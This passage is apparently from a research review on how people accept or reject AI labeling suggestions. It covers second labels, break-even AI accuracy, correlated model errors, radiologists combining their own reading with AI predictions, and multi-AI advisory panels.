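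These percentages describe a typical person judging a typical film review, so they differ a little from the group averages.

When the second label contradicted the AI's, people accepted fewer of the AI's labels, whether those labels were right or wrong. For high-agreement workers, acceptance fell by 20 points when the AI was right and 24 when it was wrong. On the log-odds scale, which accounts for the different starting points, the fall was slightly larger for right labels (1.21 against 1.14). Contradictions from medium-agreement workers affected right and wrong labels almost equally. So in these two groups, a contradiction seems to have made people stricter about the item without helping them work out which source was right. On the log-odds scale, a contradiction lowered acceptance of wrong labels more than right ones only in the low-agreement group (1.37 against 0.93).

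A matching second label did not raise acceptance in any group, though one would expect it to reassure people. Acceptance of correct labels stayed about the same, with small falls that could be due to chance, while acceptance of wrong labels fell significantly. One possible explanation is that people who expect to see a second label look a little harder at every item, and so find some of the AI's errors even when the second source made the same mistake.

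The time people spent is loosely consistent with this. The medium- and low-agreement groups, which took longer than the control group, also had the larger falls in acceptance of wrong labels that both sources had given. But nobody spent long on the texts, and people may have spent some of the extra time puzzling over the conflicting labels.

### Better discrimination without reading

Second labels could help people tell correct AI labels from wrong ones in a third way, by serving as evidence about the item. This requires neither attention to the text nor any change in trust. According to Lu and colleagues, the high-agreement workers contradicted the AI on about 18% of the items it got right and 40% of those it got wrong. If a reviewer who never read the text became 20 points less likely to accept any label these workers contradicted, correct acceptance would fall by about 4 points and over-reliance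 by 8.

This explains much of the gap between the two effects in the high-agreement group. It can't explain much of the gap in the low-agreement group, because those workers contradicted the AI almost as often when it was right (69%) as when it was wrong (73%). Over-reliance in that group still fell about twice as much as correct acceptance. That difference must come from how reviewers responded to the items, so the low-agreement group is the best evidence in this experiment that reviewers themselves got better at telling correct suggestions from wrong ones.

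### How far the two regressions can be compared

When the two labels agree, the evidence that a second label affects right and wrong labels differently is weaker than the daggers suggest. In the medium-agreement group, a matching second label lowered the log-odds of acceptance by 0.25 for right labels and by 0.75 for wrong ones. Only the drop for wrong labels is significant, but that doesn't show that it is significantly larger than the drop for right labels.

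The table in Lu and colleagues gives no standard errors, but their minimum values can be worked out from the significance levels. Even with those minimum values, none of the three groups would show a significant difference between right and wrong labels if the estimates were independent. They are probably not independent, since the same people contributed to both regressions. A proper test would use a single regression covering all twenty items, with a term for whether the second label's effect depends on the AI being right, and might give a somewhat stronger result.

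Coefficients from separate logistic regressions are also hard to compare, because each model expresses effects relative to the variation it leaves unexplained, which can differ between models. The same coefficient can therefore represent a larger change in one model than in the other. Converting the coefficients to probabilities makes them easier to read but does not remove this problem.

The figures for wrong labels again come from five film reviews. The low-agreement workers matched the AI on only four of their fifteen judgments of these reviews, so the 66% in the table is based on people's responses to at most four of them.

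### A different pattern in Experiment 2

Experiment 2 used the same film reviews and drew on the same high- and low-agreement workers, so the same effects of attention should appear in its results. The next table converts its regressions in the same way, with separate columns for people who believed the second label came from an AI and those who believed it came from a person.

| Second label | AI right, second source "AI" | AI right, second source "human" | AI wrong, second source "AI" | AI wrong, second source "human" |
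|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 85% | 75% | 75% |
| High agreement, agrees | 78% | 77% | 69% | 73% |
| Low agreement, agrees | 55% | 67% | 68% | 51% |
| High agreement, disagrees | 77% | 79% | 66% | 67% |
| Low agreement, disagrees | 70% | 71% | 51% | 58% |

Agreement again did not raise acceptance in any condition, and this time people accepted fewer correct labels even when the second label matched them. Among those who thought the second source was an AI, acceptance fell significantly, from 85% to 78% with high-agreement labels and to 55% with low-agreement ones. Better attention doesn't easily explain why people would reject a correct label that both sources had given.

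In the high-agreement groups, acceptance hardly depended on whether the second label matched the AI's on that item. People who thought the second label came from an AI accepted 78% of correct labels when the two matched and 77% when they didn't. This is consistent with general distrust, where people accept fewer labels overall after seeing some conflicts. It is hard to reconcile with Experiment 1, where a contradiction from a high-agreement worker lowered acceptance of correct labels by 16 points more than a match did.

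Neither explanation fits the 55%, which means that people rejected correct AI labels more often when a low-agreement source supported them than when it contradicted them. In Experiment 1, people accepted 83% of correct AI labels when labels from the same workers matched. The low-agreement workers matched the AI on only 14 of their 45 judgments of the correctly labeled items, so the 55% may reflect which items those happened to be, though that would not explain the change between experiments. It may also be an error in the table, since other statistics reported for Experiment 2 appear to contain mistakes.

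The regressions give a fairly clear result about disagreement in Experiment 1 and conflicting results about agreement. Lu and colleagues treat them as exploratory. They suggest an explanation close to distrust. People may use the rate of agreement as a shortcut for judging the AI's accuracy, then adjust how much they rely on it without making much effort to work out which individual labels are right. If so, always showing a second label could even reduce effort, because comparing two labels is easier than reading. The exit survey asked participants to estimate the AI's accuracy, which would be a natural way to test this explanation, but the article does not report their answers.

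### Judging an AI's record without feedback

To distrust an AI in this way, people need some impression of how often it is wrong. In the procedure Lu and colleagues describe, nobody told participants the right answers as they worked. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested what people learn about an AI under such conditions.

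In the most relevant of their four experiments, 420 psychology students first answered 30 reasoning questions, each with two possible answers. They then received an AI's advice on five of the questions and could change their answers. For the first four, the AI was either always right or always wrong. On the fifth, which the student had answered correctly and with great confidence, it recommended the wrong answer. Some students discussed each question with the AI in a chat. Others saw a single line stating the supposedly correct answer, much like a suggested label. In half of the conditions, students were also given the right answer after each question.

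Students adjusted their reliance to the AI's record only when someone told them the answers. With this feedback, 25% of the students who saw one-line hints switched to the wrong answer if the AI had been right before, and 6% if it had been wrong before. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. The chats were more persuasive but followed the same pattern. With feedback, 67% of students switched if the AI had been right before, and 21% if it had been wrong. Without feedback, 38% and 48% switched, and the difference was not significant.

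An earlier experiment in the same paper suggests that they had still noticed some difference in accuracy. Without feedback, students rated an AI that had always been right as less often mistaken than one that had always been wrong (3.0 against 4.0 on a seven-point scale). But on a final question they had been unsure about, they followed the two AIs about equally often, in 90% and 89% of cases.

Jones and colleagues did not test second labels, and five questions make a short history, but their results make the distrust explanation more plausible. In the film-review experiments, the second label was the only regular outside evidence of the AI's performance, and people may have used it as a substitute for feedback. But it showed whether a worker agreed with the AI rather than whether the AI was correct. The agreement rates that Lu and colleagues report imply that the low-agreement workers labeled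 only about 42% of the items correctly, compared with 75% for the AI. If people lost trust in the AI because those workers kept contradicting it, they were relying on the less accurate source.

The students' trust also tended to start high, and to fall more when they saw errors than it grew when they saw successes. Something similar could explain why a matching second label never increased acceptance in the film-review experiments. People who already expect the AI to be right learn little from a match, but a contradiction gives them a reason to doubt it.

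### When agreement does make people accept more

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, agreement had the opposite effect. The 240 participants judged from used-car advertisements whether each asking price was reasonable or too high. All of them saw an AI's overall verdict, and some also saw two partial verdicts from the same AI, one based only on the photographs and one only on the technical details. Half of all participants also received written explanations. The researchers chose the advertisements so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time both when the two partial verdicts matched and when they differed. Participants therefore could not use agreement between the partial verdicts to judge whether the overall verdict was right.

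People who saw only the overall verdict accepted it in 68% of cases when it was right and 56% when it was wrong. Adding the partial verdicts and explanations raised both rates by about nine points, to 77% and 65%. The value of *d*′ calculated from these rates barely changed, from about 0.3 to about 0.4, while the threshold *c* fell from −0.31 to −0.56. Participants became more willing to accept the AI's advice but hardly any better at judging it. Their accuracy rose from 62% to 67% because the advice was usually right, but they would have reached 75% by accepting all of it.

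Most of the effect of showing the partial verdicts came from cars on which they matched. For those cars, showing them raised acceptance of right overall verdicts from 71% to 80%, and of wrong ones from 62.5% to 75%. When the partial verdicts differed, showing them changed almost nothing. Participants treated agreement as confirmation and ignored disagreement. The film-review participants did the reverse, reacting to disagreement but taking no reassurance from agreement.

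The source of the extra opinions may explain some of this. In the film-review experiments, conflicting opinions came from different sources. In the car experiment, all the opinions came from one AI, whose overall verdict already drew on both the photographs and the technical details. There were only two possible verdicts, so when the verdicts based on each type of information alone differed, one of them matched the overall verdict. Participants could easily conclude that the AI had already resolved the disagreement. The car experiment also differed in that its participants had experience of buying or evaluating used cars, and the software made them spend at least 20 seconds on each advertisement.

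The evidence about wrong verdicts is limited here too, since it comes from eight cars with matching partial verdicts and eight with differing ones. Participants caught more errors on the cars with differing partial verdicts even when they couldn't see those verdicts, so some of those cars were probably easier to judge. But chance is unlikely to explain the difference in how people responded to matching and differing verdicts (*p* < 0.001).

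Together with the film-review experiments, the study suggests that extra opinions can raise or lower people's acceptance threshold, and don't automatically make them more distrustful. There isn't strong evidence in either case that people used the extra opinions to examine the item more closely.

### The reviewer's own opinion

A reviewer who sees both labels may also have their own opinion. Psychologists who study advice have found that people usually give their own opinion more weight than it deserves, a habit called egocentric discounting.

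In *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments*, Yaniv and Milyavsky asked students to estimate the dates of historical events, then showed them two, four or eight estimates from other students and let them revise their own. The students kept their first estimate unchanged in about 40% of cases, although fewer than 5% of those estimates were correct. The advice still reduced their average error by 27% to 33%, but they would have done better by taking the median of all the estimates, including their own.

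When students had four or eight estimates to consider, their revisions looked most like they had dropped the one or two furthest from their own and averaged the rest. A second experiment tested this by giving each student one estimate close to their own and one further away. Students gave their own estimate an average weight of 0.71, compared with the one third it would have had if they had weighted all three equally. They generally gave more weight to the closer advice, though in one of the analyses students who knew less about the subject did the opposite.

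One explanation Yaniv and Milyavsky give is that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not for anyone else's. This applies well to labeling tools, which often show a label without any reasons. A reviewer who disagrees with such a label has no argument to weigh against the passages they remember. In the film-review experiments, neither the AI's label nor the second label came with reasons, and Lu and colleagues suggest that showing the second person's reasoning might help reviewers resolve conflicts.

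Film-review participants may have had an opinion to protect even though they never had to give an answer before seeing the labels. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2011), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, show that people can have such an opinion without being asked to state it first. They gave 89 people six other people's estimates of the calories in various foods, without first asking for the participants' own estimates. Half of the participants knew which food each set of estimates referred to, and half saw only a letter in place of its name.

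The people who knew the food were more confident but less accurate, with an average error of 76 calories against 66 for those who didn't. Both groups would have done better by averaging the six estimates, which gave an error of about 54. The answers of those who knew the food were further from that average, presumably because the food's name led them to form their own opinion and favor the estimates close to it.

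These results apply only partly to labels. With two categories, a label can't be close to the reviewer's own judgment without matching it, and the reviewer can't settle on a value in between, as they could with numerical estimates. When the AI and the second source disagree about a film review, one of them will match the reviewer's first impression. A reviewer who gives their own opinion more weight than advice will side with that source, so they will tell right labels from wrong ones about as well as they would have from their first impression alone.

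Most film-review participants can't have formed much of an impression of the text in a few seconds, so they were closer to the people who saw a letter instead of the food's name. In Experiment 1, they accepted about half of the AI's wrong labels that a low-agreement worker contradicted, as expected if they gave the two sources equal weight. But they accepted 73% of the correct labels that such a worker contradicted, so even a glance at the text may have helped them judge.

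Reviewers who know their subject may respond less to a second label. In the experiment on historical dates, students with better knowledge gave their own estimate a weight of 0.83, compared with 0.60 for the others. If the same holds for labeling, a second label would help experts avoid fewer of the AI's errors than it would hurried crowd workers, but it would also lead experts to reject fewer correct labels.

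## When a second label raises accuracy and when it lowers it

Whether a second label raises or lowers accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. If that share is *a* (the *p* of the first formula), then with two possible labels

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × fall in over-reliance − *a* × rise in under-reliance.

In the high-agreement group of the first film-review experiment, over-reliance fell by 11.97 points and under-reliance rose by 6.10. The AI was wrong on 25% of the items and right on 75%, so the drop in over-reliance raised accuracy by 0.25 × 11.97, or 3.0 points, and the rise in under-reliance lowered it by 0.75 × 6.10, or 4.6 points. The result is the net loss of 1.6 points mentioned earlier.

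The gain and the loss cancel when *a* equals the fall divided by the sum of the fall and the rise, here 11.97/18.07, or 66%. If the AI is less accurate than that, the same two effects would raise accuracy. The table applies these effects to AIs of different accuracy. Its last column shows how many times worse an accepted error would have to be than a rejected correct label for the second label to be worth showing.

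| AI accuracy | Change in final accuracy | Required cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +2.9 points | 0.5 |
| 60% | +1.1 points | 0.8 |
| 66% | 0 | 1.0 |
| 75% | −1.6 points | 1.5 |
| 90% | −4.3 points | 4.6 |
| 95% | −5.2 points | 9.7 |

The medium- and low-agreement groups have almost the same break-even point, 65% and 67%, because over-reliance fell about twice as much as under-reliance rose in both. For a second label to help when the AI is right 90% of the time, over-reliance would have to fall more than nine times as much as under-reliance rises. Lu and colleagues also note that second labels are more likely to lower accuracy when the AI is more accurate, but they don't calculate the break-even point.

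The break-even point of 66% is a rough estimate. If stable differences between people account for a fifth of the variation in their decisions, as assumed earlier, it could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 95%. The similar results from the other two groups are weaker support than they seem, because all three groups share one control group and the same five wrong labels.

### What each mistake costs

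With two possible labels, accepting an AI error and rejecting a correct AI label can lead to the same final mistake. If the AI labels a hateful post "not hateful" and the reviewer accepts, the post stays up. If the AI correctly labels it "hateful" and the reviewer rejects that label, the post also stays up. The harm depends on which wrong label the item ends up with, so accepted errors do more harm than rejected correct labels only if they tend to leave items with the more harmful wrong label.

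In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) estimated how radiologists weigh false alarms against missed conditions by comparing the probability each radiologist gave for a condition with whether that radiologist recommended treatment or follow-up. The median radiologist treated a false alarm as half as bad as a missed condition.

If a missed condition does twice as much harm as a false alarm, the ratio of harm from an accepted error to harm from a rejected correct label depends on the kinds of labels involved. When all of the AI's errors are missed conditions, and the correct labels that reviewers reject are all cases where it rightly found nothing, the ratio is 2. This is above the 1.5 required for an AI that is right 75% of the time, so a second label would be worth showing. When the AI's errors are all false alarms, and the correct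 labels that reviewers reject are all detected conditions, the ratio is one half, and a second label does more harm than the accuracy figures suggest.

Accepted AI errors may also do more harm in training data than reviewers' own mistakes. An AI that misreads sarcasm will mislabel many sarcastic posts in the same way, and a model trained on those labels can learn the mistake. Reviewers' own mistakes may be more scattered. But the second label costs money, so at the break-even point the organization has paid for no gain in accuracy.

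### The two effects may change with the AI's accuracy

The table assumes that over-reliance always falls by 12 points and under-reliance always rises by 6. Lu and colleagues used one AI with one error rate, so their experiments can't show whether the changes would be the same size for AIs with other error rates.

Over-reliance can't fall far if it is already low. The clinicians in the 2021 experiment accepted about 17% of the wrong labels from software that was right 85% of the time. Even if a second label had prevented all of those acceptances, and the clinicians had corrected every label they rejected, accuracy would have risen by only 2.6 percentage points. A three-point rise in under-reliance would have cancelled that gain.

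The number of conflicts also depends on the AI's accuracy. If the second source is right 75% of the time and its errors are independent of the AI's, it will contradict 45% of the labels from an AI that is right 60% of the time, but only about 28% of those from an AI that is right 95% of the time. If reviewers lose trust with each conflict, they would lose less with the better AI, and the second label should then cause smaller drops in both the errors and the correct suggestions they accept.

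People may also over-rely more on a better AI, so a second label could reduce over-reliance by more. In IBM's study, people accepted 26% of the stronger AI's wrong labels and 11% of the weaker one's. These influences partly offset each other, so the figures for 90% and 95% are less certain than the one for 75%.

If there were more than two labels, and reviewers found the right replacement for a wrong label three-quarters of the time, the break-even point in the film-review example would drop from 66% to 60%.

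### Where AI systems fall relative to break-even

The AI in the film-review experiments was right on 77.6% of its test items, which is above the estimated break-even point. The model for German tweets was close to that point, at 68% accuracy on tweets held back from training.

Some current models do much better on questions with fixed answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best model tested answered 90.5% of multiple-choice questions correctly. A labeling AI with that accuracy would lose about 4.4 points if reviewers reacted as they did to the high-agreement labels. But answering legal questions is a different task from labeling, where accuracy depends on how clear the categories are and how difficult the items are, so an organization has to measure accuracy on its own data.

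Determining whether an AI's accuracy is above the break-even point takes a fairly large sample. If an AI labels 75 of 100 expert-checked items correctly, its true accuracy could be from about 66% to 82%, a range that reaches down to the break-even point. With 300 correct out of 400, the range narrows to about 71% to 79%.

The sample should also come from the items that people will review. Suppose an AI is right 92% of the time overall, and an organization automatically accepts the 80% of labels that the AI is most confident about. If 98% of those labels are right, the AI is right on only 68% of the items left for reviewers. A second label that would lower accuracy across the whole dataset might not lower it on these items.

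### What an ideal reviewer would infer

Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds, shows how much a second label should change a reviewer's mind. An AI that is right 75% of the time has odds of 3 to 1 of being right. Suppose the second source is also right 75% of the time and makes its errors independently. It will match the AI's label 75% of the time when the AI is right and 25% of the time when the AI is wrong, so a match triples the odds to 9 to 1, or 90%. A contradiction divides the odds by three, leaving them at 1 to 1, or 50%.

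If the AI is right 95% of the time, the odds that its label is correct start at 19 to 1. When the same second source disagrees, the odds fall to about 6 to 1, so the AI is still right in 86% of disagreements. When the two agree, the AI is right 98% of the time.

A reviewer who knows nothing about the item except the two labels should therefore always follow the more accurate source. The second label can't raise the reviewer's accuracy above that source's, however often the two labels conflict. If each source is right 75% of the time, the reviewer will be right on 75% of the items overall, whichever source they side with when the labels conflict.

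A second label becomes useful when the reviewer has a third piece of evidence, such as their own reading of the text. Suppose that reading is also right 75% of the time, independently of the two labels. If the reviewer's reading and the second label both disagree with the AI, the odds that the AI is right fall to 1 to 3, and the reviewer should reject its label. A reviewer who always went with the majority would be right 84% of the time.

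However, if the AI is right 95% of the time, the odds are still about 2 to 1 that it is right after the same two disagreements, so the reviewer should accept its suggestion. Two independent sources that are each right 75% of the time can outweigh an AI only if it is right less than 90% of the time. These figures apply when the reviewer's reading is equally reliable on every item. But reviewers are almost certain about some items, such as a figure with two digits swapped, and they should override even a very accurate AI on those.

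Participants in the film-review experiments followed only half of this reasoning. They accepted fewer labels when the two labels disagreed, but no more when they agreed.

### How much the film-review workers' labels were worth

Lu and colleagues report how often each set of workers matched the AI when it was right and when it was wrong. The AI was right on 75% of the items. Bayes' rule then gives the share of AI labels that were right among those the workers matched and among those they contradicted.

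| Workers | Their own accuracy | AI right after a match | AI right after a contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | 72% | 80% | 57% |
| Medium agreement | 52% | 77% | 73% |
| Low agreement | 42% | 78% | 74% |

A contradiction from a high-agreement worker was a good reason to look again. Contradictions from the other two sets were almost useless as evidence, because the AI was right nearly as often after one as it was overall. Participants had no feedback to show them which workers were reliable, and they accepted far fewer AI labels after contradictions from all three sets. A contradiction did not make the AI more likely to be wrong than right in any of the sets, so someone who relied only on the labels would have done best by accepting all of the AI's.

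The low-agreement workers could have been at most 55% accurate, whatever their skills. With two possible labels, a worker is right on an item either by matching the AI when it is right or by contradicting it when it is wrong. These workers matched the AI on 30% of the items. At best, the AI was right on all of those items, and the workers contradicted it on all of the 25% it got wrong.

The same reasoning limits accuracy at the other levels of agreement. A worker who agrees with this AI on half of the items can be at most 75% accurate. One who agrees on 77% must be between 52% and 98% accurate. Lu and colleagues chose workers by how often they agreed with the AI, which also largely determined how accurate the second labels were.

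An experiment could separate the two by holding agreement fixed. Suppose the AI labels 20 items and gets 15 right. One source contradicts the AI on all five of its errors and on five of its correct labels, so it agrees with the AI on 10 items and is right on 15. A second source matches the AI on all five errors and on only five of the correct labels, so it also agrees on 10 items but is right on five. If reviewers use agreement as a shortcut for judging the AI, both sources should lower the AI's acceptance rate by about the same amount overall.

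### When both sources make the same mistakes

The calculations for an ideal reviewer assumed that the two sources make errors independently. In practice, their errors can be correlated, meaning that when one is wrong about an item, the other is more likely to be wrong too. For example, a sarcastic film review can mislead both a person and an AI, and two AI models may have learned from much the same text. When errors are correlated, a match between the two labels is weaker evidence that they are correct, and the second label repeats more of the AI's errors.

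The next table shows this for two sources that are each right 75% of the time. A correlation of 0 means their errors are independent, and 1 means they always make the same errors.

| Correlation of errors | How often the labels match | AI right after a match | Share of AI errors repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 90% | 25% |
| 0.2 | 70% | 86% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 81% | 81% | 63% |
| 0.8 | 93% | 77% | 85% |

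When the two sources contradict each other, the AI is right half the time in every row, because both are equally accurate. But as the correlation rises, they contradict each other less often, which leaves fewer chances to find an error.

The correlation between the film-review workers' errors and the AI's also varied. It was about 0.4 for the high-agreement workers, close to zero for the medium-agreement workers and about −0.4 for the low-agreement workers. This difference, like those in agreement and accuracy, may have contributed to the results.

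Correlations between AI models' errors can be much higher. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Part of this correlation probably arises because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when something unlikely happens. The human range also comes from earlier research, where the questions may have been more or less predictable. The gap is still large enough to suggest that a second AI often adds less independent information than a second person.

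A more accurate second AI may still repeat the first one's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models tend to have more strongly correlated errors. On one set of questions, two models from different companies with no publicly stated connection gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions they both got wrong.

When a task has only two labels, two sources that are both wrong always agree, so that last figure matters only for tasks with more labels. In those tasks, agreement should in principle be stronger evidence that a label is correct. If two sources are each right 75% of the time, make errors independently and choose at random among three wrong labels, they are right 96% of the time when they agree. On the Colombian law questions, however, models that failed on the same question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time.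 At that rate, the 96% falls to 91%, barely above the 90% for two labels.

The same tendency makes it hard to remove errors by asking more models. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the Colombian law questions correctly, fewer than the best single model did, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of them. If the models' errors had been independent, a majority vote of 15 models that were each right only 70% of the time would have been right about 95% of the time.

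### Radiologists and an AI that was usually better than they were

Most film-review participants had little information of their own to combine with the labels. Radiologists have much more. The radiology experiment had no second label, but it tested how well radiologists combine their own information with an AI's prediction.

In the latest version of their paper, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) report results from 227 professional radiologists who read chest X-rays of past patients. The experiment had four setups, because radiologists either saw or didn't see an AI's estimated probability for each of several medical conditions, and either saw or didn't see the patient's clinical history, which the AI never used.

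The researchers split the radiologists between three designs:

- In the first, 159 radiologists read 15 different patients' X-rays in each condition.
- In the second, 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget their earlier answers.
- In the third, 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the AI's predictions and then again with them.

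Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers combined the opinions of five experienced chest radiologists to decide which answers were right. These radiologists had seen the clinical histories, which may favor participants who also saw them and puts the AI at a disadvantage.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participating radiologists. Seeing its predictions brought their estimates 18% closer to the AI's but did not improve their accuracy on average. Seeing the clinical histories did help, bringing their estimates an average of 4% closer to the experts' verdict. The researchers estimated that ideally combining a radiologist's reading with the AI's prediction would have been more accurate than using either alone.

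Gains in some cases and losses in others roughly cancelled out in the average. The AI's predictions raised radiologists' accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and lowered it when the AI was uncertain. They also raised accuracy for radiologists who had been unsure and lowered it for those who had been confident that a condition was absent. This second pattern may partly be regression to the mean. The study grouped cases by the radiologists' unaided answers and used those same answers as the baseline, so some of the most confident correct answers would have become less accurate on any second reading. Grouping cases by the AI's confidence avoids this problem.

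### Too little weight and overlapping evidence

To explain the losses, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight radiologists gave each source. In their model, which adds up evidence as log-odds, an ideal reviewer would give a weight of 1 to both their own opinion and the AI's new evidence. Radiologists gave their own opinion a weight of 0.88 and the AI's evidence only 0.26.

Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of a condition at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and the AI's independent evidence favors the condition by 4 to 1. Combining the two should give a probability of 50%, but with the estimated weights, the radiologist ends up at about 30%.

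Giving the AI's predictions too little weight would waste some of their value, but it can't explain why they sometimes made radiologists' decisions worse. A radiologist who moves in the right direction but not far enough will still make equally good or better decisions. In the best-fitting model, radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

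Radiologists who ignore the overlap between the AI's information and their own can adjust their estimates in the wrong direction. Suppose a condition affects 10% of patients, and a radiologist thinks a particular patient has a 60% chance of having it. The AI's estimate is 30%. Taken alone, that looks like further evidence for the condition, because it is three times the usual rate. But if the AI usually gives a much higher figure for X-rays that look this suspicious, its 30% is a reason for doubt. A radiologist who ignores the overlap will then raise their estimate when they should lower it.

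In the November 2025 revision, Agarwal and colleagues grouped the radiologists' unaided readings by how ignoring the overlap would change them. In 25% of cases, it would move the estimates in the right direction without overshooting, and the AI's predictions brought them 11 points closer to the experts' verdict. In 54%, it could make the radiologists overshoot, and their estimates ended up about 3 points further away. In 22%, it would move the estimates in the wrong direction, and they ended up about 4 points further away. Averaged across all cases, the effect was close to zero. The grouping again uses the radiologists' unaided answers, so regression to the mean may explain some of the differences.

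A reviewer with two labels faces the same difficulty. To judge how much weight to give matching labels, they would need to know how often the sources are both wrong on the same item, and labeling tools rarely give them a reason to think about that.

These mistakes affect who should decide each case. Agarwal and colleagues used the AI's prediction to assign each case to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the prediction. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lungs, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If it costs far more, radiologists should decide about half of the cases, most without seeing the AI's prediction. If radiologists had combined the prediction with their own judgment ideally, many more cases would have gone to radiologists who could see it. The calculation assumes that radiologists would read their assigned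 cases as they did in the experiment, but they might behave differently if they knew the AI had already decided the rest.

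## Several AI opinions, competing advisers and opposing arguments

A single second label can only match the AI's label or contradict it. A panel of several AIs can also be unanimous, nearly unanimous or almost evenly split, which gives a reviewer more evidence but may also be harder to resist. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, compared panels of one, three and five AIs. Their 260 participants came from Lancers, a Japanese crowdsourcing site, and each made 50 predictions of one kind from short profiles:

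- Income: whether an American adult in the 1990s earned more than $50,000 a year.
- Recidivism: whether a defendant in Florida would reoffend within two years.
- Dating: whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet their partner again.

The AIs were decision trees, simple programs that predict by checking a profile's features one at a time. Tsuchiya and Baba trained many of them on the same 500 cases and kept those that were right on exactly 35 of the 50 test profiles, or 70%. A language model then turned each tree's three most influential features into a short written explanation. Participants gave a first answer, read the AIs' advice one at a time, and gave a final answer. Their first answers were right 64% of the time on average.

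On the income task, people with three AIs were right 73.7% of the time, compared with 70.6% for people with one (*p* = 0.012). On the dating task, the medians were 68% and 64% (*p* = 0.002). Panel size made no significant difference on recidivism, and five AIs were not significantly better than one on any task. With 26 to 32 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit of the larger panels. The 68% on dating is still below the 70% that participants would have reached by accepting every answer from any one of the AIs.

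### Unanimous and divided panels

Participants answered before seeing any advice, so Tsuchiya and Baba could calculate RAIR and RSR, which cover the cases where a person and the AI initially disagreed. The next table gives RAIR and one minus RSR, so both columns show how often people switched from their own answer to the AI's. For panels, the AI's answer is the majority answer.

| Task | Advice | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
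|---|---|---|---|
| Income | One AI | 59% | 51% |
| | Three AIs, divided | 46% | 40% |
| | Three AIs, unanimous | 90% | 79% |
| Recidivism | One AI | 36% | 27% |
| | Three AIs, divided | 31% | 25% |
| | Three AIs, unanimous | 54% | 58% |
| Dating | One AI | 42% | 44% |
| | Three AIs, divided | 37% | 35% |
| | Three AIs, unanimous | 59% | 68% |

People switched less often to both right and wrong answers with a divided panel than with a single AI. A second label had the same effect in the film-review experiments, although here the single-AI figures come from different people and the differences are mostly small. A unanimous panel had the opposite effect, and people switched to its answer far more often than to a divided panel's. This difference was significant in all three tasks for both right and wrong answers.

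Neither kind of panel made people much better at telling good advice from bad. In the recidivism and dating tasks, people switched to a unanimous panel's answer at least as often when it was wrong as when it was right. Similarly, in the used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, more detailed advice raised acceptance of right and wrong verdicts about equally.

The figures for unanimous wrong panels are the least certain in the table because such cases were rare, especially for participants with five AIs. In the dating task, the mean and standard deviation of RSR for unanimous panels of five are possible only if nine or fewer of the 32 participants ever faced a unanimous wrong panel after first answering correctly.

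### How much a dissenting vote should count

If the AIs are equally accurate and make errors independently, Bayes' rule implies that only the margin of the vote matters, because each opposing vote cancels one in favor. A 2–1 or 3–2 majority therefore deserves the same trust as a single AI's answer, and a 4–1 majority deserves the same trust as a unanimous panel of three.

The next table compares this with how often participants who had first disagreed with the majority switched to its answer.

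| Vote | Chance the majority is right, if errors are independent | Switched: income | Switched: recidivism | Switched: dating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–0 | 70% | 54% | 33% | 43% |
| 2–1 | 70% | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| 3–2 | 70% | 30% | 21% | 28% |
| 3–0 | 93% | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| 4–1 | 93% | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| 5–0 | 99% | 88% | 67% | 65% |

Among votes with the same margin, people followed the majority less often when more AIs dissented. Some of this caution may have been justified, because the trees learned from the same cases. Their errors were therefore not independent, and they may have divided mostly on profiles that were hard for all of them. But the 3–2 votes seem to have given people little useful guidance. Accuracy did not change significantly between the first and final answers in any task after a 3–2 vote, while it rose in all three after a 4–1 vote. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute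 the lack of improvement to confusion and information overload. People's confidence also fell after 3–2 votes on income and recidivism.

Larger panels also produce more divided votes. Three independent AIs with 70% accuracy would all agree on 37% of cases, and five would all agree on only 17%. This may be one reason the five-AI panels brought no clear gain, even though a majority vote of five such AIs would be right more often than a majority vote of three.

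### Conformity and shared mistakes

Psychologists say people may go along with a group because they think it knows better (informational conformity) or because they want to avoid standing out (normative conformity). In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, volunteers took a visual test with obvious answers while the experimenter's accomplices unanimously gave a wrong one. According to *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), volunteers gave wrong answers 2.8% of the time against one accomplice, 12.8% against two and 33.3% against three, and larger groups did not raise the rate further. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) recounts that a single ally reduced conformity from about 32% to 5.5%.

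It is less clear that people feel this kind of pressure from machines. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes two replications of Asch's experiment with robots, one that found significant conformity and one that did not. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants reported little pressure, averaging between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. The researchers also tested whether felt pressure and the AIs' perceived intelligence correlated with how often people switched. Only three of the 18 correlations were significant, and chance alone would produce about one.

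In a second study, 88 new participants saw panels of three AIs with human faces, names and a conversational tone. These human-like features did not significantly change accuracy or reliance. If people had mainly wanted the panel's approval, one might expect more human-like advisers to have influenced them more.

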